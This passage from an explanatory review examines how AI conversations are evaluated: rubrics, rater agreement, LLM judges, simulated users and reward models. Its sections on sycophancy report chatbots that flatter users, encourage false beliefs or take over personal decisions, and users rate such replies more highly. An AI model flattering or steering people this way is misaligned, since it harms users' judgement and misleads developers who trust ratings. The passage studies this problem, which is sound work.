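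A criterion can also be flexible without being vague. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) says criteria should be objective, true or false, and about one thing only. This kind of advice can lead people to write narrow criteria, such as one that requires an exact number of examples. But one of the paper's example criteria accepts any of three named Nobel laureates, so several answers can pass and graders have little to argue about. Advisers' acts are harder to list than laureates, but definitions and examples of each accepted act would help. According to Rein and colleagues, the clinicians who disagreed about whether a reply had recognised a user's distress lacked this kind of instruction.

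Averaging the scores of more raters can make up for remaining disagreement, though it is expensive. If we treat the 0.61 for the overall rating as the reliability of one rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.82 for the average of three raters and about 0.95 for twelve. Extra raters can't fix the advice-givers' rubric, because each of them would give one adviser 0.8 and an equally successful one 0.2.

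## Do ratings, process scores and outcomes point the same way?

The job conversation got full marks for open questions and 3 out of 5 from the person who took part, and it ended well. One conversation can't show how often such scores diverge, so researchers compare two kinds of score for the same conversations. The agreement is usually weak to moderate, and some chatbots that people rate more highly leave them with worse judgement.

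### Skilled therapists and patients who recover

Psychotherapy has the longest record of such comparisons. Outside raters listen to recorded sessions and score how closely the therapist follows the treatment's methods (adherence) and how skilfully they use them (competence). Researchers then compare the scores with how patients are doing at the end of treatment.

*Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, Derubeis and Barber, 2010) combined the results of 36 studies and found almost no relationship between patients' outcomes and either therapists' adherence to the treatment method or their competence in delivering it. A later review of 62 studies with 8,210 patients, *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022), found a small correlation between competence and outcomes but still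 none for adherence.

The working alliance predicts outcomes better. It is the collaboration between patient and therapist, including their bond and their agreement on goals and how to reach them. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 studies covering more than 30,000 patients. The correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.278 for face-to-face therapy and 0.275 for therapy over the internet.

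A correlation of *r* is easier to picture as a bet on two patients. If both scores follow bell curves, the patient with the higher process score also has the better outcome with probability

½ + arcsin(*r*) / π

| Score | Correlation with outcome | Chance that the higher-scored patient does better |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence (Webb and colleagues) | 0.02 | 51% |
| Competence (Webb and colleagues) | 0.07 | 52% |
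| Adherence (Power and colleagues) | 0.06 | 52% |
| Competence (Power and colleagues) | 0.17 | 55% |
| Alliance (Flückiger and colleagues) | 0.28 | 59% |

Even the best of these is a poor guide to one patient.

### Why the correlations are so low

Webb and colleagues suggest that adherence and competence may matter little for symptoms, but they urge caution because results varied so much between studies. Several other explanations are possible.

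Many of the studies were too small to detect a weak correlation reliably. The average sample in the later review had 90 patients, and a study of that size would detect a true correlation of 0.17 only about 36% of the time. Clinical trials also train and supervise their therapists closely, so the therapists differ less in competence. If this halved the normal spread in competence, a true correlation of 0.30 would shrink to about 0.16. Power and colleagues therefore suspect the relationship is stronger in ordinary clinics.

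The ratings are imperfect too. On average, raters heard only about a third of the sessions. Some older studies counted particular acts, such as one kind of interpretation, instead of using a validated scale. Patients also affect how competent a therapist looks, and *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* notes that raters may need several sessions to score competence reliably.

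A correlation also assumes that each extra point of skill brings the same benefit. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* reports no such steady trend, although the most competent 10% of therapists had the best outcomes and the least competent 10% had the worst. A minimum standard might therefore be useful even where a finer ranking isn't.

Finally, the right method can differ between patients. In the earlier example, half of an adviser's clients need advice and half need questions. The right approach helps 90% of clients and the wrong one helps 50%. If advisers chose an approach at random, adherence to an advice-giving manual would have zero correlation with success, because advice and questions would each help 70% of clients. But the correlation between success and using the approach the client needed would be 0.44. So technique can matter a great deal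 even when adherence has almost no correlation with success.

The small correlation for competence is uncertain. In studies that took account of which patients shared a therapist, it was 0.03, but that estimate came from only 517 patients and its confidence interval ran from −0.15 to 0.21. *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis of the relationship between adherence, competence, and outcome* (Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar, 2019) reports the opposite pattern in therapy for children and adolescents, with a small significant correlation for adherence (0.096) and none for competence.

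Power and colleagues also examined treatment integrity, which combines adherence and competence with how clearly the treatment differs from other therapies. Its correlation with outcome was 0.15, and 0.23 in the studies that accounted for therapists. These correlations are mildly encouraging for broader process scores, but the second comes from three samples, and researchers don't define integrity consistently.

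### Is the alliance a process score?

The alliance score is often a participant rating, based on patients' responses to statements such as "My therapist and I respect each other". Flückiger and colleagues say that nobody can point to a single reply and code it as "the alliance". So the score that best predicts recovery is a rating of the relationship as a whole rather than a count of what the therapist did.

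A patient who feels better may credit the therapist, which would produce a correlation between alliance and outcome even if the alliance had no effect. A patient in a good mood may also rate both the therapist and their own symptoms more favourably. The patient's mood can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation was similar whether patients, therapists or observers rated the alliance.

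The first is harder to rule out. *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2020) describes a continuing debate over whether the alliance is only a by-product of how patients start out and what else happens in therapy. According to *Psychotherapy Works*, comparing therapists rather than patients shows that therapists who build better alliances on average also have somewhat better results. Early improvement in individual patients can't easily explain that, although some therapists may see easier patients.

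The relationship also varies with the setting. *Alliance and Treatment Outcome in Family-Involved Treatment for Youth Problems* reports a correlation of 0.18 in treatment that involved a young person's family. None of these figures describes a single conversation, since therapy usually consists of many sessions and the outcome comes after the last one.

### Agreeable replies and unrepaired quarrels

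Higher ratings of the alliance go with better outcomes, but in other cases higher ratings can go with worse outcomes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found this with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much. In three experiments with 2,405 people in the US, the researchers randomly assigned participants to receive replies that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done in a conflict.

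In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read one reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows how much the endorsing replies raised or lowered the average answer.

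| Question | First imagined conflict experiment | Second imagined conflict experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were you in the right? | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Would you try to repair the relationship? | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| How good was the reply? | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would you ask this adviser again? | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People liked the agreeable replies more but were less willing to apologise or change their behaviour after reading them. Of those who received agreeable replies, 50% apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 75% of the rest.

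In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. The wording was identical, but people rated the reply 0.64 points higher when told that a person had written it. The label did not significantly affect whether they felt in the right or wanted to make amends. A chatbot's ratings could therefore change for reasons unrelated to its effect on people.

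The outcome here is people's stated intentions immediately afterwards, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. In the live chats, some people may have had nothing to apologise for, so being less willing to apologise wasn't necessarily worse. That objection doesn't apply to the imagined conflicts, where readers had agreed on who was at fault. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. The results therefore show the difference between endorsement and disapproval, not the effect of endorsement alone.

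People do notice some faults in advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people were less likely to adopt moral advice when an AI justified it badly. But people can mistake flattery for a merit, and participants often described the agreeable chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

### Before and after the regret

A study of real conversations suggests that the timing of a rating matters. In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic and academic researchers (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might reduce a person's control over their own life. They called this disempowerment potential and divided it into three kinds. Claude might encourage false beliefs, make moral judgements on the person's behalf, or take over decisions and actions that depend on the person's values, such as writing every message to a romantic partner.

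The researchers used a language model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds were more likely than average to get a thumbs up.

They then looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval was still above average when people seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on a judgement or a script that wasn't really their own. Many of those who had acted said they regretted it, for example because a message they had sent "wasn't me".

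Part of that drop comes from the method, because regret was often one of the signs the researchers looked for, and people who express regret are less likely to give a thumbs up. The contrast still makes sense, because someone who has sent the message and seen the reply knows something about the outcome, whereas someone who has come to believe something false doesn't know it's false. Asking for the rating later would help in the first case but not necessarily in the second.

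The comparison has other weaknesses. Only some users leave feedback, and they may differ from the rest. The researchers saw conversations one at a time, so they missed anything people did afterwards but didn't mention. They also couldn't tell how the same person would have rated a different reply. People who ask for help with a hard decision could be both more grateful and more likely to get risky replies, even if the risk isn't why they approve. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by using random assignment, and the two studies together make a stronger case than either does alone.

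Severe cases were rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, the most common kind, severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000. A chatbot's average rating could therefore be a fair guide to most of its conversations but misleading about the most harmful ones.

### A good doctor on paper

Developers often test a chatbot without users and assume that if it does well, it will help people. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this assumption with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a sensible person might consider for each one.

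Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios. Some could consult one of three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, usually a web search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios directly, and had another language model play the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
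|---|---|---|
| Language model with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient with a language model's help | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real person with a language model's help | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People given a language model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs.

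Information was lost between people and models in both directions. In a close reading of 30 conversations, 16 people left important details out of their first message, and only seven of them mentioned more symptoms later. Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when the models were given the full scenario. About half of the people whose conversation included a relevant condition left it out of their answer. The models typically suggested about two conditions, of which only a third were right, and people were barely better than chance at picking the right ones.

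Small differences in wording could also change a model's advice. Two people described the same kind of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. A model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The tests without people didn't even predict which scenarios would cause trouble. Accuracy on related exam questions had little connection with how well people did, and some models scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario where fewer than 20% of their users succeeded. Simulated patients weren't much better. For each extra 10 points of simulated accuracy in choosing what to do, real accuracy rose by only 2 to 3 points, depending on the model. For naming conditions, it didn't rise at all. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model, but a good substitute for real users should have done much better.

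One reason is that the simulated patients were too alike. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. Real people varied in what they mentioned, what they asked and whom they believed.

The trial took place in late 2024, and current models are much more capable. A model that asks about symptoms the user left out and gives one clear recommendation might close much of the gap. Bean and colleagues say it's unclear whether higher scores on medical tests will bring better results for users, and only a new trial can settle that. Participants were also acting out a scenario, so they had less reason than someone in pain to describe every symptom.

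Artificial tests can also make a chatbot look worse than it is. One evaluation reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. The test made the chatbot choose from four options and didn't allow clarifying questions. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) gave five newer models cases both in that format and as messages like those patients write. They attribute the failures to the format. Their messages are more realistic than exam questions, but they don't test whether a frightened person would mention the crucial symptom or follow the advice.

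*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues from such results that developers should test a chatbot's first contact with a patient separately, instead of inferring its quality from the accuracy of the final diagnosis. The same applies to career advice, where a person may ask whether to leave a job before they know what is bothering them.

### The person in the conversation and the person reading it

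Outside raters can match participants closely if they are asked a clear question. In *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas (2019) asked eight people to complete 30 tasks with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Users rated each reply by itself from 1 to 5 for half of the tasks, and for the other half they rated the interaction so far after each turn. Two groups of three outside raters then listened to the recordings, one group for each kind of rating.

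| | Each reply by itself | The interaction so far |
|---|---|---|
| Turns rated | 950 | 700 |
| Correlation between outside raters | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Correlation with users' ratings | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| The same, corrected for noise in the outside ratings | 0.77 | 0.49 |

The last row is a rough estimate. When raters barely agree with one another, they can't agree closely with anyone else. The average of three raters' scores that correlate at 0.20 has a reliability of about 0.43 by the Spearman–Brown formula. Dividing 0.32 by the square root of 0.43 gives 0.49, so noise in the outside ratings explains only about a third of the gap between the two methods. Users may also have found the running rating harder to give.

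The outside raters had trouble with the running rating partly because they had to restart it whenever the user moved on to an unrelated goal, and their agreement on where this happened was very low (kappa = 0.16). Open-ended conversations have the same problem, since a person who starts by talking about their job may end up talking about their marriage.

The better method had some advantages that coaching lacks. Its scale measured whether Alexa understood and carried out a request, which raters can usually tell from the recording. Raters could also use what the user said next, such as an annoyed repetition of the same command. In the looser voice-chatbot conversations that Ghazarian and colleagues studied, outside raters agreed with users much less.

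Scores for single replies can still help predict how people judge a whole conversation. In another part of the Alexa study, ten people rated 1,042 complete conversations, and a statistical model predicted whether they were satisfied. Adding estimated ratings for each reply raised the model's accuracy from 68% to 79%. The test set had only about 100 conversations, so the true gain could be considerably smaller or larger.

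### When can one score replace another?

Even if higher ratings go with better outcomes among the users of each version of a chatbot, a developer who relies on ratings to compare versions can choose the wrong one. Suppose that among users of any one version, each extra rating point goes with 0.3 points more willingness to repair a quarrel. A developer who saw that a new version had raised ratings by 0.46 points would expect willingness to rise by about 0.14. But if the new version got its higher ratings by flattering people, as in the live chats, willingness would fall by 0.49.

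Participants' ratings can replace an outcome measure when people can see the result before they answer. Users know at once whether Alexa cancelled the right appointment. They can also say whether they felt heard, since nobody is better placed to judge. They usually can't tell straight away whether a decision was wise or a new belief is true, so those questions need a later survey or an independent check.

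Outside raters can replace participants when the transcript shows both the goal and the result. This is worth testing on a sample that both groups have rated, using the same instructions the outside raters will get later. The Alexa results show how much those instructions can matter. Participants still need to be asked about feelings they never expressed.

Process scores are useful even without a link to outcomes when the behaviour matters in itself. A chatbot that encourages self-harm has done something wrong even if the person comes to no harm. A good outcome can't replace a process score in checking for dangerous advice, because the person may have ignored the advice. But to use process scores to forecast who will recover, researchers need evidence that changing the behaviour changes the result, and the therapy correlations don't provide it.

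Simulated users are a cheap way to find faults for developers to examine, such as opposite replies to nearly identical messages. Given the medical trial's results, it would be rash to use simulated users to estimate how many real people will succeed.

Detecting a correlation of 0.28 between two scores takes about 100 conversations with both scores, given the usual 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detection. A correlation of 0.17 takes about 270 conversations, and 0.07 takes about 1,600. To choose between two chatbots, it is better to assign people to them at random and collect both scores. If ratings favour one chatbot and outcomes favour the other, ratings can't replace outcomes in that choice, even if the two correlate strongly among each chatbot's users.

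## Can a language model stand in for raters who disagree?

Judge models can now match clinicians' verdicts on specific criteria at least as closely as clinicians match each other's. But when people disagree on a question, a model that gives a single verdict can match only some of them, and its apparent accuracy depends on what researchers compare it with.

### One person, the majority or everyone

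Suppose 100 careful people read the job conversation and 60 approve of it. Researchers could compare a judge's verdict with the verdict of one person picked at random, with the majority's, or with the whole 60/40 split.

| Judge | Matches one random person | Matches the majority | Distance from the split (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always approves | 60% | 100% | 0.24 |
| Always disapproves | 40% | 0% | 0.40 |
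| Approves in 60% of runs | 52% | 60% | 0 |

The judge that always approves agrees most often with a single reader and with the majority, but its verdict leaves out the objection that 40 people share. Because it always picks the more popular answer, it agrees with a randomly chosen reader 60% of the time, while two randomly chosen readers agree with each other only 52% of the time.

Whether a model should predict the raters' majority verdict or how they split depends on the purpose. The majority verdict is enough for someone who wants to know what most readers think. To review every conversation that at least 30% of readers would fail, a service needs the split, because a conversation can reach that threshold and still pass by majority.

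In practice, the "majority" usually comes from a small panel. Three raters drawn from these 100 people would reject the conversation by majority vote about 35% of the time. A judge that correctly predicted what most people think would be marked wrong on about a third of such conversations.

### Comparing a judge with a spread of labels

Dialogue researchers were scoring systems against a spread of labels before judge models became common. In the dialogue breakdown detection challenges, a series of competitions that began in Japan in the mid-2010s, annotators marked each chatbot reply as a breakdown in the conversation, a possible breakdown or no breakdown. Often about 30 people labelled the same reply. The competing systems estimated what share of people would choose each label, and one of the measures for scoring these estimates was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

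JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*), where *M* = (*P* + *Q*) / 2

*P* is the share of people who chose each label, *Q* is the system's estimate of those shares, and *M* is the average of the two. KL(*P* ‖ *M*) is the sum of *p* × log₂(*p*/*m*) over the labels, and it is larger when *M* describes *P* less well. The divergence is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For the judge that always approves, *M* is 80/20, the two KL terms are 0.15 and 0.32, and half their sum is 0.24.

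This measure ignores the order of the labels. If everyone gives a conversation 2 out of 5, a judge that predicts 3 and a judge that predicts 5 both get the worst possible score. The dialogue quality tasks at NTCIR, a Japanese series of evaluation workshops, therefore used measures that take order into account. In these tasks, annotators rated conversations between customers and helpdesks on five-point scales. One of the measures, normalised match distance, compares the share of people who gave at most 1, at most 2 and so on with the shares the system predicted. It adds up the gaps and divides the total by one less than the number of points on the scale. The judge that predicts 3 gets a distance of 0.25, and the one that predicts 5 gets 0.75.

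Distribution-based scoring needs many raters. Even with 30 raters, an observed share of 60% is uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way. Raters also make careless mistakes, so a judge that matches their labels perfectly reproduces those mistakes along with their opinions.

The rating form can distort the spread too. Raters usually have to pick one verdict even if they find several reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this forced choice and proposes having raters tick every verdict they consider reasonable instead. Suppose 40 of the 100 readers find only approval reasonable, 20 find only disapproval reasonable, and 40 could accept either. If those last 40 split evenly when they have to choose, the form records 60 approvals and 40 disapprovals, even though 80 readers would accept a judge's approval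 and 60 would accept its disapproval.

Guerdan and colleagues express the distortion as

*O* = *F*(*Eθ*\*)

where *θ*\* is the true share of raters who hold each set of acceptable verdicts, *E* describes how often they misreport their set by mistake, *F* describes how they pick one verdict from it, and *O* is the shares that the form records. Different values of *θ*\* can produce the same *O*. The form would also record 60/40 if no reader were flexible, but then only 40 readers would accept the judge's disapproval.

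A judge can therefore look inaccurate just because it chooses differently from people when several verdicts are reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The usual validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings. The effect may be larger or smaller for conversations, but the remedy only requires changing the form.

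### Three judges and three clinicians

*DistressBench*, the benchmark of crisis conversations, compares its judges with individual clinicians and with the clinicians' majority verdict. Rein and colleagues tried all 455 possible panels of three from 15 language models and kept the one that agreed best with the clinicians. That panel consists of Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it decides each criterion by majority vote.

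| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| One clinician with another | 0.640 |
| Judge panel with one clinician | 0.732 |
| Judge panel with the clinicians' majority | 0.821 |

The panel of judges agreed with individual clinicians more than the clinicians agreed with one another, but this doesn't mean it is more expert than they are. Suppose every clinician applies the same standard but misjudges 10% of criteria, and replies meet half of the criteria. Two clinicians would then agree 82% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.64, as in the benchmark. If three more clinicians with the same error rate graded the replies by majority vote, their majority would be correct on about 97% of criteria, because two of them would rarely misjudge the same one. It would agree with any other clinician about 88% of the time, for a kappa of 0.76, which is slightly higher than the judges' kappa.

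Rein and colleagues also note that a majority of three raters averages out noise in a single rater's judgments. The example assumes that raters make independent mistakes, but some of the clinicians' disagreements came from different standards. In those cases, too, a judge gains by matching the more common view, as the judge that always approves does. It would be fairer to compare one judge with one clinician, or the panel with the majority of three new clinicians.

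Choosing the best of 455 panels and testing it on the same 75 tasks could also have inflated the figure. To check, the researchers left out one task, chose the best panel using the rest, and tested it on the omitted task, repeating this for every task. Kappa was 0.726, and 0.721 when they left out a fifth of the tasks at a time, so selection had inflated the result by only about 0.01.

The winning panel's lead over the runner-up was too small to distinguish from chance. The 308th-ranked panel, which shared no judges with the winner, still reached 0.718. Hundreds of panels therefore agreed with the clinicians more than the clinicians agreed with one another, as one would expect if averaging produces much of the effect. The 308th panel also ranked the 25 tested models in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.996), but its scores averaged 4.5 percentage points lower, so scores from different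 panels aren't comparable.

The judges agreed less with individual clinicians on questions that the clinicians themselves disagreed about. Their kappa was 0.845 for criteria about crisis services but only 0.488 for recognising distress, where clinicians differed on whether a reply has to name the distress. The panel still gives one verdict on each of these criteria, so whichever reading the judges tend to adopt becomes the benchmark's standard without anyone having chosen it.

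Agreement on separate criteria also doesn't establish that the total score measures how good a reply is. The clinicians said whether they would send each reply. By their own marking, the replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, and the others met 58.2%. When a reply they would send was compared with one they wouldn't, the one they would send met the larger share of criteria about 63% of the time. This only weakly supports the total score, partly because the clinicians hardly agreed on which replies they would send.

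### Matching people only where they agree

In GrowLoop, a system by Lin and colleagues, the judge must give the same verdict as the three experts when they all agree. When the experts disagree, the judge's verdict only has to be reasonable. Lin and colleagues object to using a majority vote when raters disagree because it imposes a single answer where people have none in common. They also object to matching the distribution of ratings because that rules out a reasonable verdict that none of the raters happened to give.

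A language model drafted a rubric from 50 conversations, each with four replies on which the experts were unanimous. A judge model then applied the rubric. The system looked for recurring causes of the judge's mismatches with the experts, revised the rubric and repeated the process. Over ten rounds, the judge's agreement with the experts on distinguishing good replies from mediocre ones rose from 65.4% to 86.6%.

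The test used 355 pairs of replies from new conversations, with each pair answering the same conversation. It included only replies with unanimous ratings. The table compares GrowLoop with a judge that had no rubric and with ICAI, the strongest of nine alternatives. ICAI derives a short list of selection rules from examples.

| Method | Same result, ties included | Better reply chosen, half credit for a tie | Rank correlation |
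|---|---|---|---|
| GrowLoop | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| ICAI | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Judge without a rubric | 0.25 | 0.42 | −0.21 |

A rubric clearly helped. GrowLoop did much better than ICAI only when a judge had to recognise ties. When the experts preferred one reply, the two methods did almost equally well.

Three experts can also agree by chance on a contested reply. If opinion is split 60 to 40, nearly a quarter of unanimous panels will hold the minority view. In those cases, the method requires the judge to match a verdict most people would reject.

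The other half of the method has no comparable test. Lin and colleagues offer two examples of replies that divided the experts. In one, a user who has been joking with the chatbot late at night asks it to talk normally and says that life is exhausting. The chatbot replies casually, suggesting some water or music. The experts gave the reply 0, 1 and 2 on a three-point scale, and the judge gave it 2. The judge's reasons may be good, but any score would have matched one of the experts' scores.

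In the other example, a user with raised liver enzymes asks whether to go back to hospital for more tests. The chatbot says there is no need yet and recommends lifestyle changes and a retest in a month or two. The experts gave 2, 2 and 1 to this reply, which read like a friend's reassurance. The judge gave 0 because the chatbot had made a medical judgement and discouraged the user from seeing a doctor. This reason is good, but the score is outside the experts' range. Lin and colleagues count this as a success, so "reasonable" can't just mean "within the range of the human scores".

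Someone therefore has to decide what is reasonable, and if the system's developers decide after seeing the verdict, they can defend almost any score. A stricter test would show new experts verdicts from both people and the judge, hide which is which, and ask whether each is acceptable. The researchers would still have to choose how many experts must accept a verdict, but they could do so in advance.

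### Agreement among judges

Model judges from different companies can agree closely. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns. In one task, the user mentions early on that their couch is covered in cat hair and, more than 40 turns later, asks for flower recommendations. Lilies are poisonous to cats, so a model that recommends them fails. Three judges, GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro, marked the models' replies against written criteria. Across 77,481 decisions, pairs of judges gave the same verdict 94.1% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.835.

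This is much higher than the clinicians' 0.64, but it measures only how well the judges agree with one another. Ye and colleagues also wrote every task to have one correct answer, so the judges had little reason to disagree. Even so, Qwen 3.6 was 3 to 4 percentage points more lenient. That barely affected the ranking of the tested models, but it would matter to anyone setting a pass mark.

On contested questions, judges can agree because they share a bias. Lin and colleagues describe a user who has just turned off the heat while cooking and asks a voice assistant when to add the peppercorns. The experts preferred a one-sentence answer to a more detailed one, but all nine alternatives to GrowLoop, including judge models and reward models, chose the detailed answer or called a tie. Adding more judges with the same preference for detail would raise agreement among the judges without bringing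 them closer to the experts.

*MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025) compared language models such as GPT-5 and o3 with ten human annotators, all with a background in linguistics. The annotators read 600 conversations between chatbots and simulated users in six languages, marked whether the chatbot showed each of eight faults, and gave an overall score. The models did the same. The models came close to the annotators on repetition, factual errors and unintelligible replies, but did much worse on lack of empathy and lack of common sense, where even the best had an F1 score below 0.4. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a judge finds most of the faulty conversations and raises few false alarms.

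Differences of opinion among the annotators can't fully explain the judges' low scores, because the annotators matched one another significantly better than the best judge matched them on every fault except unintelligible replies. In interviews, several annotators did attribute their disagreements to personal opinion, and Mendonça and colleagues suggest that treating empathy as an objective question may underestimate how much people vary. Newer judges may do better, but this test may have been too easy, because GPT-4.1 helped select the conversations and the faults it could detect were overrepresented.

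The type of task also matters outside conversation. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compared a judge's scores for people's work with the average of three human raters' scores. The correlation was 0.575 for generating an image to match a clear target, but only 0.156 for inventing acronyms, which the raters scored by how funny they found them. Some of that drop reflects differences in the raters' senses of humour.

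### Simulated users

A judge also needs conversations to score. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) explains that replaying a real user's messages to a new chatbot works badly, because a recorded "yes" or "that one" may make no sense if the chatbot asks a different question. Rein and colleagues used fixed user messages, but their conversations are short, and they checked a sample to make sure the messages still fitted the models' replies. For longer conversations, developers often have another language model play the user.

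Simulated users can sound human but still behave differently from people. In *MEDAL*, annotators rated 98% of the simulated users at least 4 out of 5 for how human their messages seemed. But Mendonça and colleagues warn that such users rarely complain about a chatbot's mistakes, so the judge has one less useful clue.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured the difference by having 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from *τ-bench*, the customer-service test described earlier. They compared these people with 31 simulated users on the same tasks. For each behaviour, such as expressing uncertainty, they calculated

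similarity = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

where *M* is the simulator's figure and *H* is the people's. If people expressed frustration in 10% of messages and a simulator did so in 5%, the similarity would be 67. The researchers averaged four behaviour scores with two others, one for how closely the agent's success rates matched and one for how closely the users' ratings of the agent matched. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100. When the researchers compared groups of people with one another in the same way, the score was 92.7.

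The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike. They gave all their information early, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. This made the agent's job easier and inflated its success rate. They also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale, and its ratings of how human the agent seemed were too high by 55%. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing users.

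A fixed correction wouldn't solve the problem, because the error varies with the difficulty of the task and the user's dialect. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do the shopping tasks from the same benchmark. Simulated users made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse than it was on hard ones. They were worst at standing in for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

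These tasks have a correct end state, so developers can tell when a simulator has made the agent look too good, but a coaching conversation has no such check. If simulated clients are too agreeable and the judge takes their thanks as a sign of success, both errors raise the assistant's score. Before relying on the scores, developers could have real people from the groups they expect to serve talk to the same assistants, and check whether those people's ratings rank the assistants in the same order.

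## What should a reward model learn from conflicting judgements?

When readers split 60 to 40 over a conversation, a judge model can output the split itself, but a reward model has to turn it into a single number, which developers then train another model to raise. The standard method handles disagreement well when it comes from careless raters but badly when raters want different things, because the same votes produce the same number regardless of the reasons behind them.

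### From votes to rewards

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each reply has a reward, and the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap *d* between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

A reward gap of 0 means a 50% chance of preferring A, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities.

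Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If a share *p* of raters prefer A, the loss to minimise is

loss = −*p* log σ(*d*) − (1 − *p*) log(1 − σ(*d*))

The slope of this loss is σ(*d*) − *p*, so the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of votes. Solving for the gap gives

*d* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

With natural logarithms, a 60/40 vote gives log 1.5, or about 0.41.

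Many developers keep only the majority's choice, which discards how close each vote was. Then *p* is 1 for every pair, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models on either vote shares or majority labels from a dataset called MultiPref. On one benchmark, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.236 with vote shares and 0.295 with majority labels. Always predicting 50% would have scored 0.25. Majority labels did slightly better on an easier benchmark, so they seem to do the most harm when votes are close.

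A reward model that represents a split exactly can still produce a one-sided assistant. Suppose a language model starts out equally likely to give advice or ask questions, and the reward gap is 0.41 in favour of advice. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model has weight λ, the optimal trained model gives advice with odds of e^(0.41/λ) to 1. It gives advice 60% of the time when λ = 1, matching the share of voters who preferred advice, but about 98% of the time when λ = 0.1.

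### Careless votes

Suppose 90% of raters prefer A, but each vote has a 20% chance of being the opposite of what the rater meant. A then receives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74% of the votes.

| True split | Reward gap | Split after 20% of votes flip | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 50/50 | 0 |
| 60/40 | 0.41 | 56/44 | 0.24 |
| 75/25 | 1.10 | 65/35 | 0.62 |
| 90/10 | 2.20 | 74/26 | 1.05 |

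The gaps shrink by about half, but the better reply still scores higher and the pairs stay in the same order. Developers can make up for smaller gaps with a weaker penalty or more votes. This only works if errors are equally likely in both directions. If tired raters tend to pick the longer reply, for example, the errors can reverse the order.

### Two populations with the same votes

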